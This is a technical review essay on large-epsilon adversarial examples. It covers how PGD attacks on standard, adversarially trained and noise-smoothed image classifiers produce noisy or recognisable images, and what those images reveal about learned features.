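# Large-Epsilon Adversarial Examples as a Probe of What Image Classifiers Learn

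## How a large-epsilon adversarial example is made

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered to change this output. Most research on adversarial examples concerns alterations too small for a person to notice. A smaller line of work permits large alterations, so that people can look at the result and judge what the classifier responds to. Researchers usually write the permitted size as ε (epsilon), which gives large-epsilon adversarial examples their name.

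What a large-epsilon adversarial example looks like depends on how the classifier was trained. Suppose a researcher changes the pixels of a dog photograph step by step to increase the classifier's error. With a standard model, trained only on unaltered images, the result looks like the same dog under a layer of noise. With a robust model, trained to keep its answer under small worst-case changes to the image, the result often shows recognisable parts of another animal. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this contrast, and *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports it again for models with a form of robust training that takes less computation. The procedure for changing the image is nearly the same for both kinds of model, so most of the difference must come from the models. How much the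 resulting image can reveal about a model depends on the details of that procedure.

### Attacks, norms and robust training

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition. Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gives a class other than c the highest score at z, the distance from x to z is at most ε, and every value of z is between 0 and 1.

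The definition depends on how distance is measured, usually with the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ2 radius of 40 allows a faint change everywhere, or a change from 0 to 1 in 1,600 values, which is enough to turn a black patch of about 23 by 23 colour pixels white. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 allows every value in the picture to change by at most 0.1.

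An untargeted attack is meant to cause any wrong answer, usually by maximising the loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct class falls. A targeted attack fixes a class in advance and minimises the loss for that class. In the iterative method below, the two differ only in the label and the sign of the step (*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, 2021). When parts of another class appear in an image after an untargeted attack, the attacker did not choose that class.

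Robust models in this literature mostly come from adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss, δ for the change to the image, and E for the average over labelled images (x, y). The inner maximum is an untargeted attack on the current model. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the attacked images. Each training step attacks the current model on a batch of images and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the results, and the next step attacks the updated model on a new batch. Standard training is the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

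### Projected gradient descent

Researchers usually use the same algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), to approximate the inner maximum and to generate the pictures. For an untargeted attack in the ℓ2 norm, it works as follows.

1. Start at the original image, x₀ = x.
2. At the current image xₖ, compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest.
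3. Take a step of length η in that direction: u = xₖ + η · g / ‖g‖₂.
4. If u now lies further than ε from the original, pull it straight back to the edge of the ball: xₖ₊₁ = x + (u − x) · min(1, ε / ‖u − x‖₂). Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

For the ℓ∞ norm, step 3 adds η times the sign of each entry of g, and step 4 clips each entry of the total change to the range from −ε to ε. The robustness software library, whose developers used it for several of the papers discussed here, implements both versions in this form (see its manual page, *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*). In the ℓ₂ version, dividing by ‖g‖₂ makes η a distance in pixel space and discards the size of the gradient, so only the gradient's direction affects the picture.

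Several choices remain open, and each can alter the result. One is the objective. Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which for a target class t is −log pₜ, where pₜ is the model's probability for t. The network computes these probabilities from raw class scores, the logits z. Following the loss downhill means moving along

(1 − pₜ)∇zₜ − Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ (sum over the other classes i)

so each step raises the target's logit and also lowers those of its current competitors, in proportion to their probabilities. A researcher can instead maximise zₜ alone, which drops the second term. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried both on a network with randomised smoothing, a method that averages the output over many noisy copies of the input. They judged by eye that the logit objective gave pictures closer to the target class.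 The comparison is loose, since they also used a step size of 2.0 for cross-entropy and 0.7 for the logit.

Cross-entropy also has a numerical weakness, because its gradient shrinks towards zero when the model is almost certain of the class in the loss. Croce and Hein examined a model for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, where computer arithmetic rounded nearly every entry of the gradient to zero. PGD then failed, and the model looked more robust than it was. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the attack without changing any of the model's answers. Normalising can scale up a tiny gradient but can't recover entries that were rounded to zero. When an attack barely changes an image, the optimiser may therefore have stalled, in which case the result isn't evidence about the model's features.

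The PGD loop works with any differentiable objective. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), for example, describes PGD on a model's predictions of neural activity in a high-level visual area of the brain.

The step size times the number of steps must be at least ε, or the image cannot reach the edge of the ball. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, took 60 steps of length 1 for a radius of 40. Kaur and colleagues took 300 steps for the same radius, of length 0.7 on the robust models and 2.8 on the standard one, so even a side-by-side comparison may not use exactly the same procedure for both. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss rises for a few steps and then levels off at a value that depends on the step size, so more steps do not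 necessarily make the search more thorough.

The last of these choices is the starting point. Adversarial training usually starts from a random point in the ball, but when the goal is a picture to look at, a random start near the edge of a large ball covers the image with noise before the first gradient step. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore describes large-epsilon examples made without a random start. Random starts are useful for showing how many solutions the problem has. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images, using small ℓ∞ balls. The final losses were tightly clustered, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. If the same holds at larger radii, which they did not test, then any one picture is one of many that raise the loss equally well.

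### Training radius and probe radius

So far, ε has referred to two quantities. The training radius is the largest perturbation allowed in the inner maximization of adversarial training, and the probe radius is the largest perturbation allowed when making an image to look at. The probe radius is usually many times larger. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) uses a separate symbol for each and provides a useful scale for interpreting their values.

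A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If each lies between 0 and 1, the greatest possible ℓ2 distance between two images is √150,528, or about 388. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by 388 gives the root-mean-square change per value. A radius of 40 gives about 0.10, or 26 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, while a radius of 3 gives about 0.008, or 2 levels. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, at about 130, and they estimate that people can still recognise objects under random perturbations of up to about 30. A radius of 40 is therefore somewhat larger than the random noise people can tolerate, but less than a third of the typical distance between two photographs.

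The table gives ℓ2 settings from three studies. MNIST is a set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal.

| Study | Images | Training radius | Probe radius | Ratio | Change per value at probe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 | 0.08 |
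| Tsipras and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Santurkar and colleagues | ImageNet | 3 | 40 | 13 | 0.10 |
| Santurkar and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 300 | 86 | at most 0.77 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 3 | 30 | 10 | 0.08 |

The radius of 300 hardly limits the result. For an image whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the farthest valid image is about 296 away, so the ball excludes no valid image, and the final picture depends on where the steps lead and when they stop. *Fast Training* mentions a radius of 500, which on the same pixel scale exceeds the largest possible distance between two images.

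Training at the probe radius would not work. Tsipras and colleagues point out that changes of this size can alter what an image shows, so a model trained to keep its answer would learn wrong answers. The ℓ∞ norm has a similar hard limit, because an attacker who can move every value by 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. The training objective therefore constrains the model within a radius of 1 or 3 of the training images, but not directly at a distance of 40. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) observed that training with a small radius nevertheless changes a network's behaviour far outside that radius. This is an empirical finding that does not follow from the min-max formula alone.

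### What the perturbation records

There is one kind of model for which the meaning of the perturbation is plain. Let the score be linear, s(x) = w·x, with one weight for each pixel value. A change δ then raises the score by w·δ. Among all changes of ℓ2 length ε, the one that raises it most points in the same direction as w:

δ = ε · w / ‖w‖₂, with a gain of ε‖w‖₂

If we ignore clipping at 0 and 1, PGD moves in a straight line from x along w until it reaches the edge of the ball. It therefore adds the same pattern to every starting image, and that pattern is the weights displayed as an image.

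Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best change is ε · sign(w), which gives a gain of ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This change uses only the sign of each weight, not its size. For two pixels with weights 4 and −0.1 and a radius of 1, the ℓ2 attack moves the first by almost 1 and the second by −0.025, while the ℓ∞ attack moves them by 1 and −1. The sum also explains why tiny changes can fool a classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) observes that if n weights have average magnitude m, the gain is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

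Goodfellow and colleagues gave the example of a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. Adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel according to the signs of the weights raised the error to 99%. This sign pattern is provably the most damaging change of its size, and it matches the model's weights exactly except for their magnitudes. Yet they noted that a person could not readily connect it with 3s or 7s, which shows that a perturbation can accurately reflect a model without being meaningful to people.

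A deep network has no single weight vector w, but its gradient at a given image plays the same role. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that, to first order in ε, the loss increases by ε times the size of the gradient in the matching norm. The gradient changes farther from the original image. Mądry and colleagues found that larger adversarial perturbations correlate less with the gradient at the original image, and that some point against it. At a radius of 40, the perturbation PGD produces is roughly a sum of many gradients, most of them taken at images that are already heavily altered. It depends on the starting image and the path, so it does not show one fixed set of weights.

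Researchers study these images to learn about features. Informally, a feature is any quantity computed from an image that is relevant to classifying it. It might track stripes, a snout, or a faint, unnamed pattern across thousands of pixels. Engstrom and colleagues describe a deep network as a linear classifier acting on a list of learned features, the outputs of its second-to-last layer. PGD can change these features only by changing pixels, which affect them through all the layers in between.

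Tsipras and colleagues argue that PGD changes the pixels that most influence a model's predictions, so the changes are a clue to how the model makes them. On that reading, if attacking a robust model adds a snout to the picture, the model uses snouts, and if attacking a standard model adds static, that model relies on something like static. The linear case partly supports this inference but also shows a gap in it. Suppose a linear model gives a large weight to a pixel that is black in every photograph it will ever receive. The attack will brighten that pixel strongly, although the pixel has never contributed to a prediction on a real photograph. The perturbation measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Inferring which features the model uses on natural images requires a further assumption, that the changes that move the score most for their size in pixels are also the differences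 that decide the model's answers on ordinary photographs.

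## What the images from standard and robust models look like

The earliest reports of recognisable adversarial examples concern small digit classifiers with no training on attacked images. Tsipras and colleagues trace one report to a 2015 talk by Ian Goodfellow on radial basis function networks, which score an image by how close it lies to a set of learned centre points. When these networks had ordinary training on MNIST, targeted attacks on them produced images that resembled the target digit. This is fairly unsurprising, because raising a class's score means moving the image towards one of that class's centres, and if the centre looks like a 7, the resulting image will too.

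Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, obtained similar images from conventional convolutional networks for digits, house numbers and letters. They added a penalty on the input gradient to the usual training loss:

L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks with a penalty, weighted by λ, that is large wherever a small change to the pixels would change the loss quickly. They then altered images of digits by taking fifteen gradient-sign steps towards each of the other classes, with ε set to 0.1. For the penalised networks, the results looked more like the target digit than the original. The researchers stopped reporting accuracy for this attack because a network that labels such an image as the target digit may not be making a mistake. A pilot study with eleven people supported this view. Ross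 and Doshi-Velez also suggested that attacks on such networks might explain what the networks had learned.

One early study found the gradients of adversarially trained networks only slightly clearer than those of undefended ones. However, it used a weak form of adversarial training, with a single gradient-sign step per image and half the weight given to unaltered images. Later studies that trained against PGD got very different results.

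### The 2018 comparison

Tsipras and colleagues carried out the comparison that most later work cites. They trained a standard model, a model robust to ℓ2 perturbations and a model robust to ℓ∞ perturbations on each of three datasets. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, for Restricted ImageNet. The three models for each dataset had the same architecture but different training objectives.

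The paper first examines the gradient of the loss at unaltered images. This gradient looked like noise for the standard models but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for the robust models. The only processing was scaling and, for colour images, clipping extreme values, so the structure did not come from smoothing. The paper describes these experiments as exploratory.

They then ran untargeted PGD from test images, with the same probe radius for all three networks. The ℓ2 probe radii, listed in the earlier table, were all well above the training radii. In the ℓ∞ norm, the radius rose from 4/255 (about 0.016) in training to 0.125 in the probe for CIFAR-10, and from 0.005 to 0.25 for Restricted ImageNet, a 50-fold increase.

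The ℓ∞ settings for MNIST are an exception because the training and probe radii are both 0.3, although the main figure's caption describes the probe radius as much larger. The ℓ∞-robust MNIST model still classified about 90% of test digits correctly under attack at 0.3, so most images made from it at that radius do not change its classification. They show the direction in which its loss rises, but not what it would classify as another digit.

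In the other settings, adversarial examples for the standard models looked like noisy copies of the original images, while those for robust models trained with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations showed salient parts of another class. Tsipras and colleagues judged that people could often mistake the robust models' examples for members of that class.

They also blended each original image x with its large-epsilon version x′, using (1 − t)x + tx′ for values of t between 0 and 1. For robust models, the blend changed smoothly from one class to another and looked plausible along the way. A pixel blend of two unrelated photographs normally shows two ghostly, overlapping objects. Here x′ began as x, so the pose and background mostly line up, which probably explains much of the smoothness.

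Tsipras and colleagues drew three conclusions, the firmest of which concerns the attack itself. Some defences appear to work only because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. Following the gradients of these robust models leads to images of other classes, so the gradients do carry usable information. The models are therefore less likely to appear robust just because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

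Their second conclusion concerns features. They expected adversarial training to bring a model's features closer to human ones, because it makes the model insensitive to a set of small changes that people are also insensitive to. (They also built a toy data model in which standard and robust classifiers depend on different features.) The argument explains why a robust model should not depend on faint static. It is less clear why the remaining features should look like a snout or a wing, because insensitivity to small changes rules out some features without determining which others the model uses.

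The third was a conjecture. The blends reminded them of those from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. They suggested that the resemblance might arise because GAN training and adversarial training both minimise over one set of variables and maximise over another. They did not test the idea, and the gradient-penalised digit networks already counted against it, since their training has no inner maximisation.

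### Making images from a class score

Santurkar and colleagues turned the observation into a way of producing images in 2019. They replaced the untargeted attack with a targeted one, so that they could choose what appeared, and applied it to a robust ResNet-50. To generate an image of class y they solved

minimise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

where x₀ is a random starting image. They drew x₀ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training images of class y. For large pictures they computed this distribution on copies shrunk by a factor of four and then enlarged the samples. Each search therefore began from a coarse blur with the typical colours and layout of the class. The classifier's gradient supplied the detail, but some of the resemblance was there before the first step.

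The pictures shown are random samples, and many are recognisable at a glance. The ImageNet classifier used to make them classified only 45% of test images correctly, so a model can produce a recognisable picture of a class without being very good at identifying that class.

They also measured image quality with the Inception Score, which uses a separate standard classifier, Inception, to classify the generated images. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and its predictions vary across the set. They compared their images with those of BigGAN, then one of the best image generators.

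| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet the robust classifier scored higher than BigGAN, but its images were 224 pixels a side and BigGAN's were 256. BigGAN's score falls to 166.5 at 128 pixels. BigGAN did better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a network's internal features on generated and real images. It scored 7.4 and the robust classifier scored 36.0, where lower is better.

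Santurkar and colleagues offered an explanation for the disagreement. Their images are adversarial examples, which often work on networks other than the one they were made for, so they could make the Inception classifier more confident than their realism warrants. If so, the images contain something that affects classifiers beyond what a person sees in them. The Inception Score would then be a poor substitute for a human judge, and the distance of 36.0 would better indicate how far the images are from photographs.

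Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, then used them to turn one animal into the other. With an ℓ2-robust model, PGD added or removed stripes. With an ℓ∞-robust model, the change from zebra to horse failed, and the model appeared to have associated "horse" with blue sky. Robust training had not made this model depend on the animal. Blue sky is a large, visible feature that survives small perturbations, so a robust classifier can use it if most horse pictures in the training set have it. Santurkar and colleagues thought the task was too simple to force the model to learn much about horses, and expected richer datasets to help.

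### Inside the network

In the same year, Engstrom and colleagues asked whether the contrast between standard and robust models also appears in the features a network uses to compute its final class scores. They studied R(x), the list of outputs of the second-to-last layer, in standard ResNet-50s and in robust ones trained with a radius of 3.

Their first experiment took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂ and searched for a change δ that makes the two look alike to the network:

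minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ over δ

For the standard model, the search easily brought the layer's outputs close to those for the target while leaving the source image almost unchanged, so a person still saw the source. For the robust model, the same search produced an image that resembled the target, whether it started from different source images or from random noise. It also worked for targets from classes absent from the training data.

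They also measured the effect numerically. They restricted x₁ + δ to a ball around the source x₁ and recorded how close R(x₁ + δ) could get to R(x₂) as the ball grew. The standard model's features came close to the target's within a small ball, but the robust model's did so only when the ball was far larger than the training radius, beyond which training imposed no constraint. Changing the robust features therefore takes a large change in pixels. This measurement does not show that the change must be meaningful to people, and the evidence for that is still the pictures.

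The second experiment maximised one output R(x)ᵢ at a time, which amounts to a large-epsilon attack on a single feature instead of a class. In the robust model, a given feature produced the same kind of pattern from different starting photographs and from noise. Some patterns were easy to name, such as stripes or red limbs. In the standard model, the search also raised the feature's value, but the resulting images mostly resembled their starting points or contained patterns that were hard to describe. A standard VGG16, an older design that other researchers had found easier to visualise, still produced less recognisable patterns than the robust model.

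Engstrom and colleagues added a check that most image comparisons lack. For two randomly chosen features of the robust model, they found the test photographs that gave the highest and lowest values. The photographs with the highest values contained the same concept as the synthetic picture, which links the picture to how the feature behaves on natural images. This does not show that the feature decides the model's answers, because its influence also depends on the weight that the final layer gives it.

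Other researchers had already obtained clearer pictures from standard networks by adding constraints to the search, such as random shifts of the image at each step or a separate model of what natural images look like. Engstrom and colleagues objected that such constraints make it hard to tell how much of the picture came from the network. They used none when running the search on robust models, so the recognisable patterns had to come from the network and the starting image.

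The robust models were less accurate than the standard ones. On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of test images correctly and the robust one 57.9%. On the easier Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 98.0% and 92.4%. The two networks therefore differ in accuracy as well as in how their images look, and comparing the images side by side cannot separate these differences.

### Robustness without adversarial training

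By mid-2019, nearly all the evidence on photographs came from models adversarially trained against PGD, the same algorithm used to make the images. A model trained against PGD might just respond to it in an unusual way. Kaur and colleagues tested this possibility in 2019 using randomised smoothing, a different method of making classifiers robust.

For an ordinary network f that outputs class probabilities, the smoothed classifier is

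f_σ(x) = E[f(x + n)], where each entry of n is normal noise with standard deviation σ

Averaging limits how fast the output can change. If the smoothed classifier gives its top class probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, then its answer provably stays the same for every perturbation of ℓ2 length below

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this radius is about 0.64. Adversarial training gives no comparable guarantee for large networks. In practice the average has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

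Their network was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet whose training images had random noise added to them. Random noise is not an attack, because nobody chooses it to raise the loss. To make the pictures, Kaur and colleagues started from a random photograph, picked a random target class t and maximised the average target logit,

E[zₜ(x + n)]

within an ℓ2 distance of 40. They could not compute this average exactly, so at each step they drew 20 noise samples, computed the gradient for each noisy copy and took the mean.

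The results had visible features of the target class, as did those from an adversarially trained network, while the standard network produced a grainy copy of the starting photograph. Kaur and colleagues also repeated the image-generation experiment, starting from random seeds fitted to each class. The pictures resembled their classes but often lacked overall coherence; for example, a "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

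At a noise level of σ = 0.25, PGD tended to scatter parts of the target class across the picture. At σ = 1.0 it tended to produce a single coherent object, and σ = 0.5 fell between. Kaur and colleagues reported this pattern without explaining it. A plausible reason is that noise hides small details more easily than large shapes. At σ = 1.0 the typical noise value is as large as the whole range from black to white, so a patch of fur texture is lost, while an object that fills much of the frame can still affect the average. Larger σ also makes the classifier more robust and less accurate.

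Two further comparisons are relevant to the cause. Replacing the noise-trained network with one that other researchers had trained adversarially for smoothing produced pictures that looked about as good, even though that network has much better guaranteed accuracy. Varying the number of noise samples from 1 to 75 hardly changed the pictures beyond 20 samples. Even a single sample gave recognisable results, though they were less developed. For example, a picture of a terrier had fewer ears.

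These results show that adversarial training is not necessary for recognisable large-epsilon images. Training with noise used no attacked images and no inner maximisation. Explanations that depend on the details of adversarial training, such as the proposed link with GANs, are therefore incomplete. Together with the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, the smoothing results make it more likely that the common cause is robustness itself, or something that accompanies it. Kaur and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis, and results from a few training methods cannot establish it for all robust classifiers.

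Their comparison also does not show whether the recognisable pictures come from features learned under noise, from averaging the gradient, or from both. The smoothed classifier differs from the standard one in both its training, which used noisy images, and its gradient, which is an average over noisy copies. A single sample per step also worked, but this does not rule out averaging as a cause, because 300 steps with fresh noise also average over many samples. Separating the two causes would require averaging the gradients of a network trained without noise.

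### Studies from 2026

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (November 2026), a paper on image generation, cites the 2018 observation as a reason to steer images towards a chosen class with the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier. The paper applies the result but does not test it again.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, October 2026) offers newer evidence from a larger set of training methods. It studies model inversion, a privacy attack in which someone with access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct a recognisable face of a person in its training data. The attacker starts with a separate network that generates realistic faces and adjusts that network's input until the classifier recognises the chosen person. Each adjustment uses the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, which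 PGD also uses.

Smith and colleagues displayed these gradients for ResNet-152 classifiers trained with 13 different methods, using two people and two stages of the attack. In general, more robust classifiers had gradients with more recognisable structure. The gradients of the adversarially trained classifiers traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

They also measured a related property with an alignment score, which is the length of the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the generator can change the face it produces, divided by the length of the whole gradient. A score of 1 would mean that the generator could follow the gradient completely. The table gives the scores for some of the ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and their accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0025.

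| Training | Accuracy under attack | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to be fragile | 0% | 0.021 |
| Standard | 5.4% | 0.144 |
| Standard, last skip connection removed | 0.9% | 0.180 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.01 | 89.1% | 0.420 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.031 | 84.8% | 0.393 |

The classifier in the first row was trained with a method from *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, 2026) that deliberately teaches it to depend on features that small perturbations can reverse. Its accuracy on unaltered faces was 94.1%, almost the same as the standard model's 94.3%, but its gradient corresponds far less to how faces vary. In the ImageNet comparisons, by contrast, the robust model was also much less accurate, which is a weakness.

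More robust models did not always score higher. Removing a skip connection, a shortcut between layers, lowered robustness but raised the score, and the larger of the two adversarial training radii gave a slightly lower score than the smaller one. The gradient maps also differ from large-epsilon adversarial examples. Each map shows a single step from an image that is already a face, so its structure partly depends on where that face's eyes and mouth are.

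Smith and colleagues warn against reading too much into gradient maps. One privacy defence, which makes the classifier overconfident, had gradients that clearly traced facial features, yet the usual attack recovered the right person in 10.5% of its reconstructions. After they changed the attack's loss and raised its step size, the rate rose to 69.2%. Another defence had sparse gradients with little facial structure, and a better attack raised the rate against it from 40.1% to 87.3%. A gradient map covers only the points that one search visited, so a map without a face does not prove that the classifier has no usable information about faces.

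Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli give a less favourable picture of robust models in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). They started from random noise instead of a photograph and followed the gradient until the model gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9, with no limit on how much the image could change. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the estimate was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Nearly any noise image can therefore be altered so that the classifier confidently labels it "cat" even though it still looks like noise.

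Salvatore and colleagues repeated the analysis on 18 networks of varying robustness. The number of directions fell as robustness rose, but even for the most robust networks it remained far above the number for real photographs. Images from these networks began to match human perception only in the few classes with the lowest counts. The test was harsh in that the search pushed the models to 90% confidence, while robust CIFAR-10 models typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60 to 70%. Still, the result limits what can be concluded from the earlier pictures. A robust model often yields a recognisable image when the search starts from a photograph or a blur with the right colours, but when it starts from noise, the same kind of model can be confident about images that a person would not recognise.

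### What picture comparisons cannot settle

Santurkar and colleagues chose their examples at random, and so did Kaur and colleagues. This guards against showing only the best pictures, but not against choosing the procedure by its results. Kaur and colleagues, for example, chose their objective because its pictures looked better. That is reasonable for showing that a smoothed network can produce recognisable images, but less suitable for comparing networks, because a different objective, step size or starting image might favour a different network. A fair comparison would tune the search equally hard for the standard and robust models, or fix it for both before anyone looked at the output.

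The researchers also made most of these judgements themselves, knowing which model had produced each image and, in targeted attacks, which class to look for. A viewer who expects a terrier can find ears in an ambiguous texture. The untargeted images of Tsipras and colleagues have no target class, so a viewer may accept a resemblance to any of the other classes. Asking people who know neither the model nor the target would address both problems, but using another classifier would not, as the conflict between the two quality scores showed.

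Even when a picture is perfectly recognisable, the recognisable part may not be what changed the model's answer. PGD alters every pixel that helps its objective, so the finished image may contain both a clear snout and a faint pattern that nobody notices. The total change to the original image x is δ = v + h, where v is the visible part and h is the rest. The usual experiment measures the model's output only at x + v + h. Measuring it at x + v and x + h as well would show how much each part contributes. If x + h is enough to change the answer, the snout was not needed to change it.

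Even with a robust model, a change too small to notice could realistically be what causes the wrong answer, because robust models are only partly robust. The accuracy of the robust ImageNet model of Engstrom and colleagues fell from 57.9% to 35.2% under attack at a radius of 3. For about two in five of the images it had classified correctly, a change averaging two brightness levels per value was enough to cause a wrong answer. A search with a radius of 40 can easily include a change of that size along with the visible ones.

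## Whether noisy images mean a standard network lacks recognisable features

A standard model may rely on features a person would recognise even when an attack on it yields only a noisy copy of the photograph. Suppose the model's score is linear, with weights w = s + n, where s is a smooth, snout-shaped pattern of length 1 and n is a static-like pattern of length 10 at right angles to it. The strongest ℓ2 attack moves along w, so the snout accounts for only 1% of the squared length of the change, and a viewer sees static. But photographs vary far more in their coarse patterns than in their fine ones. If they typically vary by 50 units along the snout direction and 1 unit along the static direction, differences in the snout move the score by 50 and differences in the static move it by 10. The model's answers on photographs then depend mainly on the snout.

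A deep network may or may not resemble this example. Several groups have investigated by leaving standard networks unchanged and altering the search.

### Fooling images and simple regularisers

Some of the best evidence for the claim that a standard network lacks recognisable features comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). They used AlexNet, an early ImageNet network that misclassified 42.6% of test images. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus faint random noise, they followed the gradient of one class's probability until that probability reached 99.99%, without limiting how much the image could change. Most of the results were unrecognisable pictures, which they called fooling images. The network's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was only 86.7%.

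Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the search with regularisers, which are rules that favour some pictures over others without changing the network. The simplest rule multiplied the picture's difference from the average image by 0.99 after every step, so a pixel stayed far from average only if the gradient kept pushing it there. The pictures became more recognisable, and the average confidence was still 98.6%. A second version shrank this difference less, blurred the picture slightly at each step and reset the faintest fifth of the pixels. A third used smaller steps and more blur, and many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were clearer.

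A blur carries no information about what a dog looks like, so if blurring makes a dog's face appear, the details of the face must come from the network. The small loss of confidence also shows that the network gives nearly the same score to pictures with and without recognisable parts.

Some of the fooling images had recognisable features. Nguyen and colleagues also produced images by evolution, randomly mutating and selecting small programs that tend to draw symmetrical and repeated shapes. A person without the label would not name these pictures correctly, but the "baseball" had red stitching on white and the "starfish" had orange shapes on blue. Such resemblances are easy to find once the label is known, so the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, and in many pictures this lowered the network's confidence a little. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized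 features more than the overall structure of objects. A picture can therefore be unrecognisable as a whole even when some of the features that raise its score are recognisable.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) took the idea of steering the search much further, using CLIP models to make pictures from text prompts. CLIP is a family of models trained on pictures and their captions. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, both of which output a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. The CLIP models used here had no adversarial training.

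1. Compute the embedding u of the prompt.
2. Set up a grid of colour values P_r for each of a range of resolutions r, from 1×1, a single colour for the whole picture, up to 224×224.
3. Enlarge every grid to full size, add them together and squash the result into the range from 0 to 1: I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)).
4. Make 32 copies of the picture, shift each by a random amount of up to 56 pixels in each direction, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
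5. Compute the cosine similarity between u and the embedding of each copy, using three CLIP models, and combine the gradients.
6. Use the combined gradient to update all the grids at once, and return to step 3, for 100 rounds.

The grids matter because they change how the search uses the gradient. Let g be the gradient with respect to the full-size sum in step 3, and let U_r be the operation that enlarges grid r. A gradient step of size η on all the grids changes the sum by

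η Σ_r U_r U_rᵀ g

whereas a step taken directly on the pixels would change it by ηg. The term U_rᵀg adds up the gradient over all the pixels that one coarse value controls. In a fine checkerboard pattern, positive and negative entries cancel within each coarse cell, so only the finest grids respond. Where the gradient agrees across a broad region, every grid responds, and the coarse ones respond most. The method therefore follows the same gradient, filtered in favour of coarse patterns. It rules out almost nothing, since the 224×224 grid could draw nearly any picture alone, including static. It changes which of the many high-scoring pictures the search reaches.

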